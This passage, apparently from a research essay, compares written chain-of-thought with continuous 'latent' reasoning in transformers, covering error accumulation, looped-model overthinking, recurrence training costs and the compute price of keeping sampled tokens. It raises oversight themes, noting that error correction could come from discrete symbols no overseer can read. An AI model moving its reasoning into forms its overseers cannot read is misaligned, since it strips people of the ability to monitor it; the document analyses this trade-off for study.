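For a single number with the noise above, L = 1 gives the same standard deviation of 1.0 after 100 steps (taken as a limit, since the formula divides by zero at L = 1). The standard deviation would be about 3,000 at L = 1.1 and would never exceed 0.23 at L = 0.9. Continuous reasoning can therefore stay accurate if training teaches the model to shrink its errors. The full-bandwidth transformer, which became stable once some of its training included a third pass, may have learned to do this.

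Zou and colleagues also added noise to GPT-2 models. Written reasoning was unaffected until the noise passed a threshold, whereas Coconut's accuracy fell from the start, faster on math than on logic puzzles. But for written reasoning, they added the noise just before the model chose a token, so choosing the token could remove it. Noise in earlier layers would also enter the KV cache, and sampling doesn't remove it from there.

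Error correction doesn't require human language. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a recurrent model that converts its internal state to discrete values between rounds. A version that kept continuous states slowly became less accurate as problems got larger. A company could therefore get error correction from discrete symbols that no overseer can read.

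Discrete steps also have a drawback, because a token's embedding doesn't show how unsure the model was when it chose the token. If the model writes "17 × 4 = 64", it will add 64 to 340 and get 404, however unsure it was of the 64. Random sampling itself causes some of these errors. At the invented probability of 0.97 used earlier, the chance of drawing the right token 100 times in a row is about 5%. A lower temperature reduces this risk, and a model can also notice a mistake and correct it in later text. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) avoids the problem by having one part of the system reason in vectors and another turn them into text, so a badly chosen word can't affect later reasoning.

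Looped models have a related weakness called latent overthinking, in which further rounds undo earlier progress. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), a model called TRM solved 62.2% of difficult Sudoku puzzles after running the equivalent of 468 layers, but only 58.1% after 1,872. A version called InfiLoop, which also passes a summary of earlier rounds to later ones, reached 90.9%. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) attributes overthinking partly to drift in later rounds and reduces it with small added modules, which, like InfiLoop, don't need sampled tokens.

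Too much written reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) found that running extra rounds of computation on every question lowered overall accuracy on a graduate-level science test. It notes the same pattern in text, where more computation helps on some questions and hurts on others.

### Why recurrence slows training

A standard transformer can process every position in a training passage in parallel because all the tokens are available from the start. It can't do this if each position's input includes the previous position's hidden state, so an 8,192-token passage would take 8,192 sequential passes. Coconut needs n + 1 passes to train with n continuous thoughts.

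Wang and colleagues approximate the sequence with a few parallel passes. The first pass uses only tokens. In the second, each position also receives the previous position's hidden state from the first pass. A third pass does the same with hidden states from the second. They used one pass for 75% of the training batches, two for 22% and three for 3%, an average of 1.28 passes per batch.

The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where developers often train a model on reasoning that an earlier version wrote and need the new version's probability for every token. Unlike a standard transformer, a full-bandwidth transformer can't compute these probabilities exactly in one parallel pass. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel passes gave a close estimate, but have not tested the method in reinforcement learning. The same method could help overseers restore a finished run. On four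 math solutions, three passes rebuilt the cache with an error of about 1.2%, and the predicted next token matched 99.88% of the time.

Looped transformers avoid this difficulty because each round can process all positions in parallel. Every round still takes compute, though, and *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that these models tend to need substantially more training compute than comparable ordinary models and can run short of memory.

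Continuous thoughts are also hard to learn without written examples. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages that gradually replace written steps with continuous thoughts, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.4%, lower than the model that answered immediately.

### The price at present scales

In published experiments on math, models that replace written reasoning with continuous thoughts take fewer steps but are less accurate. Models that keep the sampled token and add feedback do better. The two full-bandwidth comparisons suggest that a billion-parameter model restricted to sampled tokens needs about 1.35 to 1.8 times as much training compute as a full-bandwidth one. At the fivefold yearly growth in compute mentioned earlier, that would put a company about two to four months behind. The estimate leaves out any reductions in compute from shorter reasoning, and nobody has published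 a similar comparison for a frontier model. Astra's results don't provide one, since OpenAI has released no matched model.

A company could measure how much capability the sampling step loses by training standard and full-bandwidth models in pairs at several sizes. Both models in a pair should get the same total compute, including the extra passes and reinforcement learning. The company should tune each design separately, because Chen and colleagues found that reusing a standard transformer's settings can hide an improvement. It should train the full-bandwidth models on their own reasoning as well as on written solutions, so that they have a chance to reason more briefly, and let the standard models produce two tokens at a time when confident.

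The company would then compare accuracy at equal inference compute, testing the full-bandwidth models with feedback on and off. It could fit a curve to the compute advantage at different scales and check the prediction with one larger run. A constant 1.5-fold advantage would mean a delay of about three months at any scale. If the advantage grew as quickly as the one Q Labs found from added depth, it would reach about 2.5-fold at 10²⁶ operations, a delay of about seven months.
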